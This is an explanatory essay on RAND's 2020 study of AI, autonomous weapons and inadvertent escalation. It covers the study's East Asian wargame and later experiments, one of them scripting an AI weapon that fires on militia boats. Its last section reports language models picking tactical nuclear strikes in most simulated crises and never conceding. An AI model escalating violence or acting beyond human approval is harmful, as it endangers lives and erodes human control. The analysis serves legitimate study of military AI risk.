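# RAND's "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" and Inadvertent Escalation from AI

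## The study, its basic concepts and its wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* is a 2020 research report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American policy institute. It examines how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons could affect deterrence and the course of military crises. The first author is Yuna Huh Wong, a wargame designer and former analyst for the US Marines. The other eight are Sebastian Joon Bae, Robert W. Button, Aaron B. Frank, Benjamin N. Harris, Burgess Laird, Osonde A. Osoba, Randall Steeb and John Yurchak. RAND calls the study exploratory and limits it to conventional crises and conflicts, in which no side uses nuclear weapons.

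Until now, deterrence has meant people trying to dissuade other people. Wong and her co-authors asked what changes once machines do part of the thinking, and whether states' methods of warning one another about the use of force would still work. In RAND's 2020 interview *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong asked, "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" Machine speed is a pace of decision and action too fast for people to review each step.

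The authors explored the question partly through a wargame, an exercise in which people play the sides in an imagined conflict and rules or umpires determine the results of their decisions. Wong justifies the method with an argument from Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate who ran wargames at RAND. People, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, but a game can confront them with such things. The study's game was set in an imagined East Asia, and its best-known result is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. That term is narrower than it sounds, and its definition depends on several other terms.

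### Deterrence, signals and crisis stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected losses or risks too great. Junichi Fukuda, who examined the RAND study in December 2020 for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, names three conditions for success. The opponent must be rational, the deterring side must have the means to back its position, and it must signal its intentions credibly. These conditions are hard to meet. An opponent may reason soundly from values that its rival does not share, and a force or warning that impresses one government may not move another. Strategists therefore speak of "tailored" deterrence, fitted to a particular opponent and situation. Fukuda points out that the more closely deterrence is tailored, the more it depends on years of knowledge about what the other side values and fears.

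*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph on escalation, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of an act, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the opponent that the act would fail. The monograph treats punishment as less reliable in a limited conflict, because the opponent may doubt that the other side would accept the consequences of carrying out its threat. Visible defences help compensate for this weakness. A state can also offer rewards or reassurance to make holding back look better than acting.

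Extended deterrence is the attempt to deter attacks on an ally. It depends on both the ally and the opponent believing in the protector's commitment. "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" (2020) concluded that autonomous and unmanned systems could affect that belief. This matters for the wargame, in which the United States backed Japan and South Korea.

Signalling is the use of words or military moves to show an opponent one's resolve, restraint or intentions. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a University of Maryland paper, describes a crisis as a point between peace and war at which opponents may signal through threats and changes in force posture and alert levels, while diplomats look for a settlement. Military signals are easy to misread. Burgess Laird, a co-author of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, gives two examples in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous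 Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A side that scales down its operations may mean to show restraint or to open a pause for negotiation, but its opponent may see only a chance to press forward. A display of resolve can also look like preparation for an imminent attack.

Crisis stability is the degree to which rivals in a confrontation can avoid war without feeling pressed to strike first. Laird uses a definition from another RAND researcher, Forrest Morgan, who describes it as the degree to which mutual deterrence can hold between dangerous adversaries in a confrontation. For Morgan, the task is to build and position forces so that a state can avoid war without backing down on important interests. The Maryland definition is slightly wider and covers any situation in which the parties have no incentive to pre-empt or escalate, whether because of mutual deterrence,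 mutual confidence or something else.

Stability fails when a government thinks waiting is dangerous. If it expects a sudden and crippling blow, it may attack first, even if it would have preferred no war. Routine military preparations for a possible war can add to the pressure because they may interfere with political efforts to prevent one. Soviet and American experts during the Cold War usually discussed this problem in terms of nuclear first strikes. The RAND study extended the concern to conventional forces.

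### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side sees as crossing a significant line. This definition comes from *Dangerous Thresholds*. Because it depends on how at least one side sees the change, a conflict can grow more violent without escalating, and a small change can count as escalation if an opponent considers it significant. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. But Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders interpreted the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

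Such lines also move over time. Germany caused a sensation in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, abandoning the customary limits on attacks against merchant shipping. By the Second World War nobody expected submarines to observe those limits, and similar campaigns by Germany and the United States caused no comparable shock.

That first German campaign is also an example of deliberate escalation, in which a state crosses a line more or less knowingly because it expects to gain. Germany hoped to strangle the British war economy. It did not want the neutral powers to join its enemies, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Berlin had expected, but Germany had still chosen to escalate. A state may escalate deliberately for direct military advantage, as Germany did, or to signal that worse will follow.

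Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. In late 1950, after expelling the North Korean invaders from the South, United Nations forces in Korea continued north. The Americans had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to communicate that it would enter the war, but it did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years.

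Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended even the act that caused it. It can result from a malfunction, a navigation error, or troops who misunderstand or ignore what their leaders want. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

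These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Threats may deter an opponent from escalating deliberately, but they cannot deter it from crossing a line that it does not know is there. The opponent first needs to know where the line is, and each side has to work out in advance where the other's lines might be. Sharing this information is awkward, because explaining why an act would be alarming can mean admitting a weakness. Reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and well-trained crews help prevent accidents, but measures meant to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

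Real conflicts seldom involve only one kind of escalation. Britain deliberately bombed Berlin after the accidental raid on London. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a more recent kind of case, in which a third party disguises its identity and launches a cyber operation against a state's nuclear command systems. The state mistakes the intrusion for the start of an enemy attack and responds deliberately, though its supposed enemy has done nothing. Johnson defines inadvertent escalation much as the RAND monograph does, as one side crossing a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers significant.

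Writers on strategy often picture escalation as a ladder, following Herman Kahn, whose 1965 book *On Escalation* set out 44 rungs from minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. *Dangerous Thresholds* criticizes this image because climbing a ladder takes effort and intention, whereas a conflict can escalate without either. The monograph instead uses the image of people crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

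### Autonomous systems and the human in the loop

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once activated, chooses and carries out actions without further human instruction. The US Department of Defense similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The "thinking machines" of the RAND title are a broader group, because many are not weapons. As Fukuda explains, the study separates systems that are "autonomous at rest", which are software with no moving body, from those that are "autonomous in motion", such as drones. It also separates systems that run at machine speed from slower ones that leave time for people to take part.

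Crossing the two distinctions gives four groups:

| | Machine speed | Slow enough to work with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous at rest** | Programs that counter cyber or electronic attacks | Systems that combine battlefield data and advise commanders |
| **Autonomous in motion** | Missile defences on ships; systems that intercept rockets fired at vehicles | Loitering weapons that search for a target; smart decoys; supply vehicles |

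Systems also differ in how much control people have over them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the machine while it acts and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone taking part in the decision. Defence against a fast cyberattack tends towards this last arrangement because human approval could come too late. A system that advises a commander keeps a person in the loop by design.

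Crews can change how autonomously some equipment operates. A missile defence system, for example, may respond automatically or operate under a supervisor who can intervene. This gave the wargame's players a new way to signal, and RAND reports that they set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment.

Autonomy is also separate from whether a vehicle, ship or aircraft is manned, meaning that it has people aboard. A remotely piloted drone is unmanned, but a human controls it. A destroyer with a full crew can carry missile defences that fire on their own. The game included both combinations, and whether a system had a crew aboard mattered a good deal to the players.

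### The wargame

When the study appeared, neither China nor the United States had large numbers of AI-equipped autonomous systems deployed forward for combat, though both were investing in them. The Pentagon had launched a programme of military innovation, the Third Offset Strategy, in 2014 and set out an AI strategy in 2019. China's 2017 development plan called for the country to lead in all areas of AI by 2030. The wargame therefore took place in the future. In Wong's description of the scenario, China was the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. AI and autonomous systems were available to everyone.

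The order of play comes from Fukuda, who cites pages 39 to 58 of the study and uses each country's name to mean the people who played it. The allied side relied mainly on human decisions and unmanned equipment, while China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had more people at risk. RAND went on to analyse this contrast.

The game opened with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the centralised AI system that supported Chinese decisions. The attack achieved little because China had not modernised its carriers enough for losing the connection to matter much.

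Japan and the United States then held large joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, a small group in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China claims. To show they could defend themselves, they set the missile defences on the participating warships to full autonomy. China watched the exercises but took no other action.

China next acted indirectly, imposing a limited blockade on Japan in which its AI directed a single destroyer to close a single port. This bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in blockading one port with one ship, and the blockade failed.

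After that failure, China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels from leaving port, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank during this campaign.

Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, including uncrewed autonomous aircraft, to break the blockade. China shot the aircraft down. Again nobody died, but the allies decided that they could no longer accept China's behaviour and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

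The submarine's crew were the first people to die in the game. Before it began, Wong and her colleagues had speculated that robots might fight a war in which they destroyed each other and hardly anyone cared or noticed. The crew's deaths ended that possibility for the players. Wong recalled that the loss "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that".

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus. The allies used their missile defences, but some missiles got through, damaging ships and causing casualties. Japan and the United States pulled their ships back beyond the range of Chinese missiles, China declared victory, and the game stopped. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers in return if play had continued. South Korea was part of the scenario but makes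 no move of its own in Fukuda's account.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems in the game "did lead to inadvertent escalation", and Wong said in the interview that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Neither RAND's summary nor the interview links this escalation to a particular move. Fukuda gives the sequence of moves but not how quickly one followed another, and he presents the sinking of the submarine as a decision Japan and the United States made after losing patience.

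## Why machine decisions might escalate a crisis

RAND says machine decision-making could cause inadvertent escalation because it is fast and because it differs from human understanding. The study also compares military forces by whether humans or machines make the decisions and whether humans are at risk on the battlefield. Each of these premises could be wrong without undermining the others. For example, even a slow machine can misread a warning, and a fast one can leave a government no time to respond even if it reads the warning correctly.

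### Speed

A government facing weapons that can decide at machine speed has reason to fear a sudden, powerful attack and has very little time to think about it. Laird argues that positioning such weapons in a crisis could therefore create pressure to strike first, even before any machine has acted. Once fighting has begun, fear of losing at machine speed could also push a side to escalate, possibly as far as using nuclear weapons, in Laird's view.

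During a conflict, leaders need time to exchange messages and consider diplomatic ways out. They lose that time if attacks and counterattacks follow one another faster than governments can confer. Military planners want this effect, which they seek by acting inside the opponent's "OODA loop", a US Air Force colonel's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. But an enemy too disoriented to fight back may also be unable to negotiate. Laird points out that doing this to a nuclear-armed state is different from doing it to Iraq or Serbia.

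Laird's main example involves the United States and Russia and goes beyond the conventional conflicts that the 2020 study covered. In a scenario set in the Baltics around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force and sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO sees this as an ordinary part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same kinds of network, so Moscow might think an attack on its nuclear arsenal has begun and use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Laird takes the underlying argument from the Georgetown professor Caitlin Talmadge, and it also applies to weapons that aren't autonomous. Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear arsenal, and autonomous swarms would increase the existing danger.

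Governments may recognise these risks and still feel unable to slow down. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans use "hyperwar", for combat too fast for people to control. If rivals hand control to machines because they fear falling behind, people could lose control of escalation and find the war much harder to end.

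Speed can also help decision-makers. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Automation can process information quickly and convey orders faithfully. For example, if automated analysis confirms a missile warning in two minutes when people would have needed ten, leaders gain eight minutes to think.

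This objection narrows the premise more than it refutes it. It mainly concerns older systems that follow if-then rules written by people, which do well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. Those who raise it also warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. Both claims can be true, because leaders have more time to decide when warnings arrive faster, but less when attacks do. The governments under the most pressure may not choose the safer uses. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky forms of autonomy to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

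Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, adds that AI could help commanders avoid errors caused by fatigue or groupthink. But Johnson doubts that better intelligence would calm a crisis. It would do so only if rivals had benign intentions, equal access to the intelligence and shared confidence in its accuracy, and rivals in a crisis seldom have all three.

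### Signals between people and machines

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In Laird's example, one side pauses its operations as an offer to talk. The other side's autonomous weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, detect only the drop in enemy activity and press forward. The weapons have worked as designed, but the side that paused sees its offer answered with an attack and has less reason to make another.

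A commander deliberately activated the weapons but never chose this particular attack, and may not have known about the pause. The escalation is inadvertent if classified by the activation, but accidental if classified by the attack, which nobody in authority intended. The classification affects the remedy. Teaching commanders which actions the enemy would consider escalatory would not have prevented the attack unless somebody had also built that knowledge into the weapons.

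People can have trouble understanding a machine's moves. In the wargame, the Americans saw no point in the AI-directed blockade of one port by one destroyer, and Fukuda treats this gap in perception as a cause of the later escalation. A system based on deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, may not give reasons that its own operators can follow, let alone the enemy. If a government cannot explain what its machine was doing, it will have difficulty reassuring anyone about it.

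When only people are involved, each side's leaders have to understand the other side's leaders. Once both sides have machines, leaders also have to understand their own systems and the enemy's, and each machine has to interpret enemy commanders and enemy machines. Johnson notes that each machine must also understand its own side's commanders. A misunderstanding at any of these points could send the wrong signal.

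But people also misread one another without machines, as Washington did when it failed to grasp China's warnings in 1950. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* observes that a deterrent threat depends on how the opponent perceives it, and that differences in culture and psychology can distort that perception. According to Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's central question during the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go. He could not learn that by counting missiles, and judging an opponent's resolve has never been foolproof.

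Laird concedes that people fail too but expects machines to magnify the problem. This claim compares machines with people, so examples of human failure cannot settle it. A machine that did no worse than people would escape the criticism. However, a person who is unsure what a pause means can wait or ask, while a weapon built to exploit openings will do neither unless someone has designed it to.

Leaders may also keep such judgements for themselves. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Senior policymakers would probably limit them because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise predicts that states will keep signalling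 to rivals and reassuring allies, with algorithms assisting human decisions.

Keeping humans formally in charge may be less of a safeguard than it seems. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that commanders can keep their authority while algorithms increasingly determine which information and signals they see, and which courses of action look feasible in the time they have. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further, arguing that human-on-the-loop supervision collapses under realistic conditions, partly because people trust machines too readily and have too little time to intervene. Fukuda points out that even with a slow system, a person who does not know the basis for a machine's advice can do little except follow it.

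So the objection is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A president can personally decide whether to offer a ceasefire, but would find it much harder to make every judgement about whether the other side is observing it, particularly if an incoming missile leaves no time for approval.

### Who decides and who is exposed

RAND compares forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and by whether people or machines are mostly present on the battlefield. According to Fukuda, RAND considered escalation less likely, and miscalculation less damaging, when people make the decisions and the forces are mainly unmanned. People can intervene before a crisis gets out of control, and a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine than when it loses a crew. Johnson adds that human involvement leaves time to find ways out of a crisis, and that people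 are likely to understand signals better than machines.

When machines make the decisions and the forces are manned, events can move too fast for humans to intervene, and the resulting mistakes kill people. According to Fukuda, escalation becomes "extremely likely" in this arrangement.

Johnson also describes a combination in which machines both make the decisions and do the fighting, and calls it the most speculative. The risk of escalation is higher because people have little part in the decisions, but a miscalculation seems less serious because fewer lives are at stake. The remaining combination, human decisions with manned forces, is close to how states have usually fought. One can infer from the other three that it should fall somewhere between the extremes, since leaders have time to stop but any mistake can kill people and create pressure for revenge.

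| | Mainly unmanned forces | Mainly manned forces |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Lower risk of escalation; miscalculation costs less | Inferred: time to intervene, but miscalculation costs more |
| **Machines decide** | Higher risk of escalation; miscalculation costs less | Highest risk of escalation; miscalculation costs more |

In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the top left of this table and China to the bottom right. Fukuda attributes much of the escalation to this contrast. China's reliance on AI produced moves that confused the Americans. Because China used a manned submarine, the allied counterattack killed people, and China then retaliated. The allies' more cautious arrangement left them reacting while China largely determined when the conflict would escalate.

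The allies had people making the decisions and few people at risk, yet they sank the submarine and caused the first deaths, which were on the other side. The level of danger therefore depends not only on a state's own mix of people and machines but also on whom it is fighting and what that opponent has put at risk.

Unmanned forces may also invite attack. Fukuda suggests that China could have seen its submarine campaign as low-risk because the targets had no crews, and counts this low psychological barrier among the causes of the escalation. *On the Radar* makes a similar argument about surveillance. A country may choose unmanned equipment because nobody would die if it were lost, but the country being watched may see less risk in attacking it for the same reason. If the first country then treats the loss as serious, the attacker has escalated without expecting to. This weakens the case that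 unmanned forces are safer, although destroying them still kills nobody.

### Software, physical systems and pace

Fukuda uses RAND's other classification, which sorts the machines themselves by physical form and speed, to estimate which ones are more likely to escalate a crisis. Faster systems are generally riskier, and systems that move appear riskier than software, but both rules have exceptions.

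Programs that counterattack at machine speed in response to cyberattacks can cause serious escalation, even though they have no physical form. A missile defence is also fast, and it physically moves, but Fukuda worries about it less because it responds to an attack and a supervisor can often intervene. The danger is that it will misidentify a target and, for example, shoot down a civilian aircraft. RAND suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, because these cases may offer lessons about how more advanced systems could fail.

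Slower systems give people more chance to intervene. Fukuda expects loitering weapons, decoys and automated supply vehicles to become the most common kind on the battlefield, and to carry a lower risk of escalation than machines that act at full speed. Software that advises commanders should be safer still, because a person always makes the decision. Yet the one-ship blockade shows that an AI-directed plan can cause trouble without split-second action. The opponent could not work out what the plan was for, and more time might not have helped.

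Including software also corrects the habit of equating autonomous weapons with drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon defines these weapons by the human operator's role in targeting, not by what the system is made of.

### Crews, allies and autonomy settings

One of RAND's insights from the game is that manned systems may be better for deterrence than unmanned ones. A likely explanation is that an attacker who kills a crew can expect a much stronger response than one who destroys a drone. Having people aboard a ship makes the threat of retaliation more believable before an attack, but it also makes retaliation more likely after one. If unmanned forces make mistakes less serious, a government that wants both strong deterrence and a small risk of escalation may have to give up some of one for the other.

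Extended deterrence requires a country to reassure its allies as well as deter its opponent. RAND reports from the game that replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker promise of protection, but it also concludes more generally that such systems could affect America's ability to reassure its allies. Both can be true, because players may accept a drone squadron as proof of commitment in an imagined crisis, while a real ally might ask why its protector no longer wants to put anyone at risk. The opponent might ask the same question and reach a different answer. Johnson notes that reassurance can even backfire if the protector's effort convinces the ally that the threat is worse than it had thought.

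Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated. This tactic resembles one in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must. In the same way, a state that hands its response to a machine gives up some of its ability to back down. Johnson suggests this tactic could appeal to a country facing a stronger opponent, and Horowitz and colleagues expect that some states might automate, or threaten to automate, nuclear launch procedures for the same reason.

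The tactic works only if the opponent knows about it. Johnson notes that such a posture would be difficult to demonstrate before a crisis, and a ship with its missile defences on full autonomy may look no different from one under human control. When the allies used that setting around the Senkakus, China only watched, which might mean that the signal worked, that China missed it, or that it had never intended to attack. Uncertainty about a machine's abilities is just as hard to exploit. Johnson, citing the RAND study, writes that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence if the opponent overestimates the machine and weakens deterrence if the opponent underestimates it.

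A state that signals this way also accepts the risks of speed. The more convincingly it gives up control, the less it can do if the machine wrongly treats a pause as an opportunity.

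## What one wargame can show, and what later experiments found

RAND's claim about speed and inadvertent escalation is based partly on a single wargame. How strongly that game supports the claim depends on what kind of game it was and what the players did.

### What an exploratory game can establish

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish exploratory wargames, which examine a new problem, from games that researchers design to run many times so they can draw inferences from the results. When a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players made their decisions. It can reveal which intelligence they ignored, or whether working in a team made them more aggressive. In a discussion afterwards, players can explain reasoning that might never come up in an interview.

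RAND's summary mentions no second run with different players and no comparison game in which the forces had no AI. RAND recommends wargaming additional scenarios, which could reveal more ways for a crisis to escalate, but measuring how often a given scenario escalates would require running it repeatedly.

The game shows that people can get from a small blockade to a battle between fleets by a route that neither side predicted. But it provides very little evidence about how likely that is. Even if the game were a fair sample of how the scenario could go, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of escalation, based on one escalation in one game, would run from 2.5% to 100%.

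One game also cannot isolate a cause. The scenario already pitted three countries against China, so the same players might have fought with ordinary ships and no AI. They might also have fought because they were playing a game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. They add that small games with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited, so RAND's game was not unusually weak in this respect.

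### The headline and the moves

The moves in Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation give RAND's claim about speed only partial support.

The missile defences are the clearest examples of machine speed in that account. China only watched when the allies set them to full autonomy around the Senkakus, and it had already launched its missiles by the time the defences went into action.

The most violent steps, the sinking of the manned submarine and China's retaliation, look like human choices, and neither required a machine's reaction time. The sinking is also better described as deliberate rather than inadvertent escalation, because a government that kills a submarine's crew can hardly expect its opponent to consider the attack insignificant.

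The earlier attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft fit the definition of inadvertent escalation better, since China may not have expected the allies to react so strongly. But Fukuda attributes these attacks to the machines' obscure behaviour and the low barrier to attacking unmanned targets, not to speed.

The low barrier is the factor more directly connected to the violence. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans, but the confusion did not lead them to attack. China hardened its position after the blockade failed, and might have done so even if a human admiral had planned the operation. Fukuda gives misunderstanding more weight, and the confusion may well have made it harder for the allies to judge what China wanted.

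Speed could still have mattered in ways that a list of moves doesn't show. China used AI in its submarine campaign, and if the AI chose the targets, the cargo ship might have sunk before any player had time to consider the consequences. Checking this would require knowing how much time passed between moves and which attacks a person approved. Fukuda's sequence gives the most support to the explanation that players are more willing to attack unmanned targets, some to misunderstanding, and the least to speed.

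Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the game, changing one thing each time. They could put a crew on the cargo ship, explain the blockade to the Americans, or slow the machines enough for people to approve every shot.

### Aircraft with and without crews

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) reports an experiment that predates the RAND study and shows how much a crew can matter. In autumn 2017, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing the same planning cell at a US air operations centre. Every team learned that forces from Katunia, a fictional autocracy, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a manned MC-12, whose crew of four had died, for the other three.

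None of the drone teams launched a military attack or tried to recover the wreckage. They preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, armed escorts for later flights or a higher alert level. All three other teams planned airstrikes, and most also sent troops into Katunian territory to recover the bodies.

Lin-Greenberg warns that there were too few games for statistical analysis. Still, the split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven teams would have ordered airstrikes whether or not the aircraft was manned, the chance of randomly assigning the manned aircraft to exactly those three would have been 1 in 35.

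The result supports Wong's recollection that the deaths of the submarine's crew changed RAND's game. It is harder to reconcile with the allies' move just before, when they responded to the loss of unmanned aircraft by killing people. One possible reason is that Lin-Greenberg's teams dealt with a single incident, whereas RAND's allied players had already faced a blockade, a submarine campaign and the loss of a ship.

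Lin-Greenberg's scenario also begins after the attack, so it tests whether people retaliate for the loss of a drone, not whether they are more willing to shoot one down. Lin-Greenberg expects states to send drones into contested areas more often and to see less risk in acting against them. Incidents might then become more frequent but less dangerous, and the experiment cannot show which change would matter more. It also tests the effect of having no crew on board rather than the effect of AI, since people fly Predators by remote control.

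### Knowing or not knowing a rival's AI

In early 2023 CSIS ran an experiment on AI and crisis decisions. CSIS objected that earlier claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, alternative scenarios and "illustrative wargames", and that nobody had tested them.

The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both groups the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in its decisions. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent whatever the players did.

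In the first round, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Before the second round, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base with cruise missiles, killing four of Green's military advisers and as many as 20 of its ally's personnel. Before the third, Purple launched much larger conventional strikes on targets including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

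The groups did not differ significantly in their crisis strategy or their ratings of the nuclear risk, but they differed in their conventional response to the large strikes in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited attacks, while those who did not know about it chose a more aggressive but still non-nuclear response. The second group argued that escalating sharply was the best way to prevent a larger war, and wanted a stronger attack to make up for its lack of intelligence information.

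Signs of this difference appeared in the first round. The group without the intelligence chose middle-strength options 60% of the time, partly to test Purple's abilities and resolve, compared with 36% for the other group. CSIS sees a possible new risk of inadvertent escalation, because a state may provoke its rival while trying to find out what the rival's AI can do.

CSIS also argues that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design cannot support a claim that strong because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS says future experiments should include a comparison group whose rival has no AI. With only 29 players, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference.

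The wargame did not test machine speed either. Purple's decisions were scripted, no autonomous system acted during the game, and the players had time to talk. Even so, some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supported decisions, partly to stop Purple from retaliating at machine speed. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse by depriving them of new information.

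Players also wondered whether Purple's warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for escalation. CSIS sees reason for optimism because wars are rare, so an algorithm trained on past events should usually predict something less serious. That may be reassuring about software that estimates the probability of war, but it is less so about a weapon that has only seconds to classify an approaching aircraft as hostile or not.

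### A weapon with an autonomy setting

In another experiment, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to decide how much control to give an AI weapon. The teams played senior American officials in a 2026 crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to a US aircraft carrier and its escorts.

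The American ships had a new AI defence system, which the briefing described as 25–30% more effective in combat when it operated without human approval. Teams could recommend letting the system choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, or leaving both decisions to people. They could also tell the ships to hold fire.

The researchers varied what the teams knew about the system. Some teams read that it had assessed threats with 70–85% accuracy in tests, and others read that its accuracy was 95–99%. The crew had either basic or extensive training. Neither difference significantly affected the recommendations.

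Better test results may not be enough to persuade people to hand over control. Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, played on the Chinese side in a similar game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. He reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) that every group kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis grew worse. RAND's allied players were more willing to use full autonomy, but they used it for missile defences, whereas the system in the Hoover game could fire on ships with people aboard.

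In the second part of the game by Lamparth and colleagues, the president used the AI weapon regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days, an American destroyer in the AI network opened fire on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties. Because the researchers scripted this accidental escalation, the game can be used to study how people respond to such a failure, but not to estimate how often one would occur.

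Some teams then learned that China was taking control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan, while others learned that it had condemned the attack but called for calm and withdrawn its boats. China's behaviour affected the teams' responses. Signals between governments can therefore still matter after a machine has made a crisis worse, at least when people have time to consider them.

Teams were also more likely to take an aggressive action in the second part if they had taken one in the first. The probability was 94%, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen a de-escalatory action. Both figures are high partly because the researchers defined aggression broadly, including gathering intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo, so the difference between the figures is more informative than their size.

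### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also asked three OpenAI language models, programs trained on large amounts of writing to generate text, to simulate the human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, but GPT-4 matched people on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Describing every member of a simulated team as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the team's actions.

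Models like these are poor substitutes for human players. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. That evidence still matters if governments let models advise them or make decisions, as the Chinese side did with its AI system in RAND's game.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have more capable successors. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each side announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

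At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy an enemy's homeland. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests that time pressure can change a model's choices, but the games did not test machine speed, because the deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time a model had to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

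Payne's program also produced accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the nuclear option it had selected. Payne's games therefore included both deliberate and accidental escalation, and the 95% figure does not measure inadvertent escalation.

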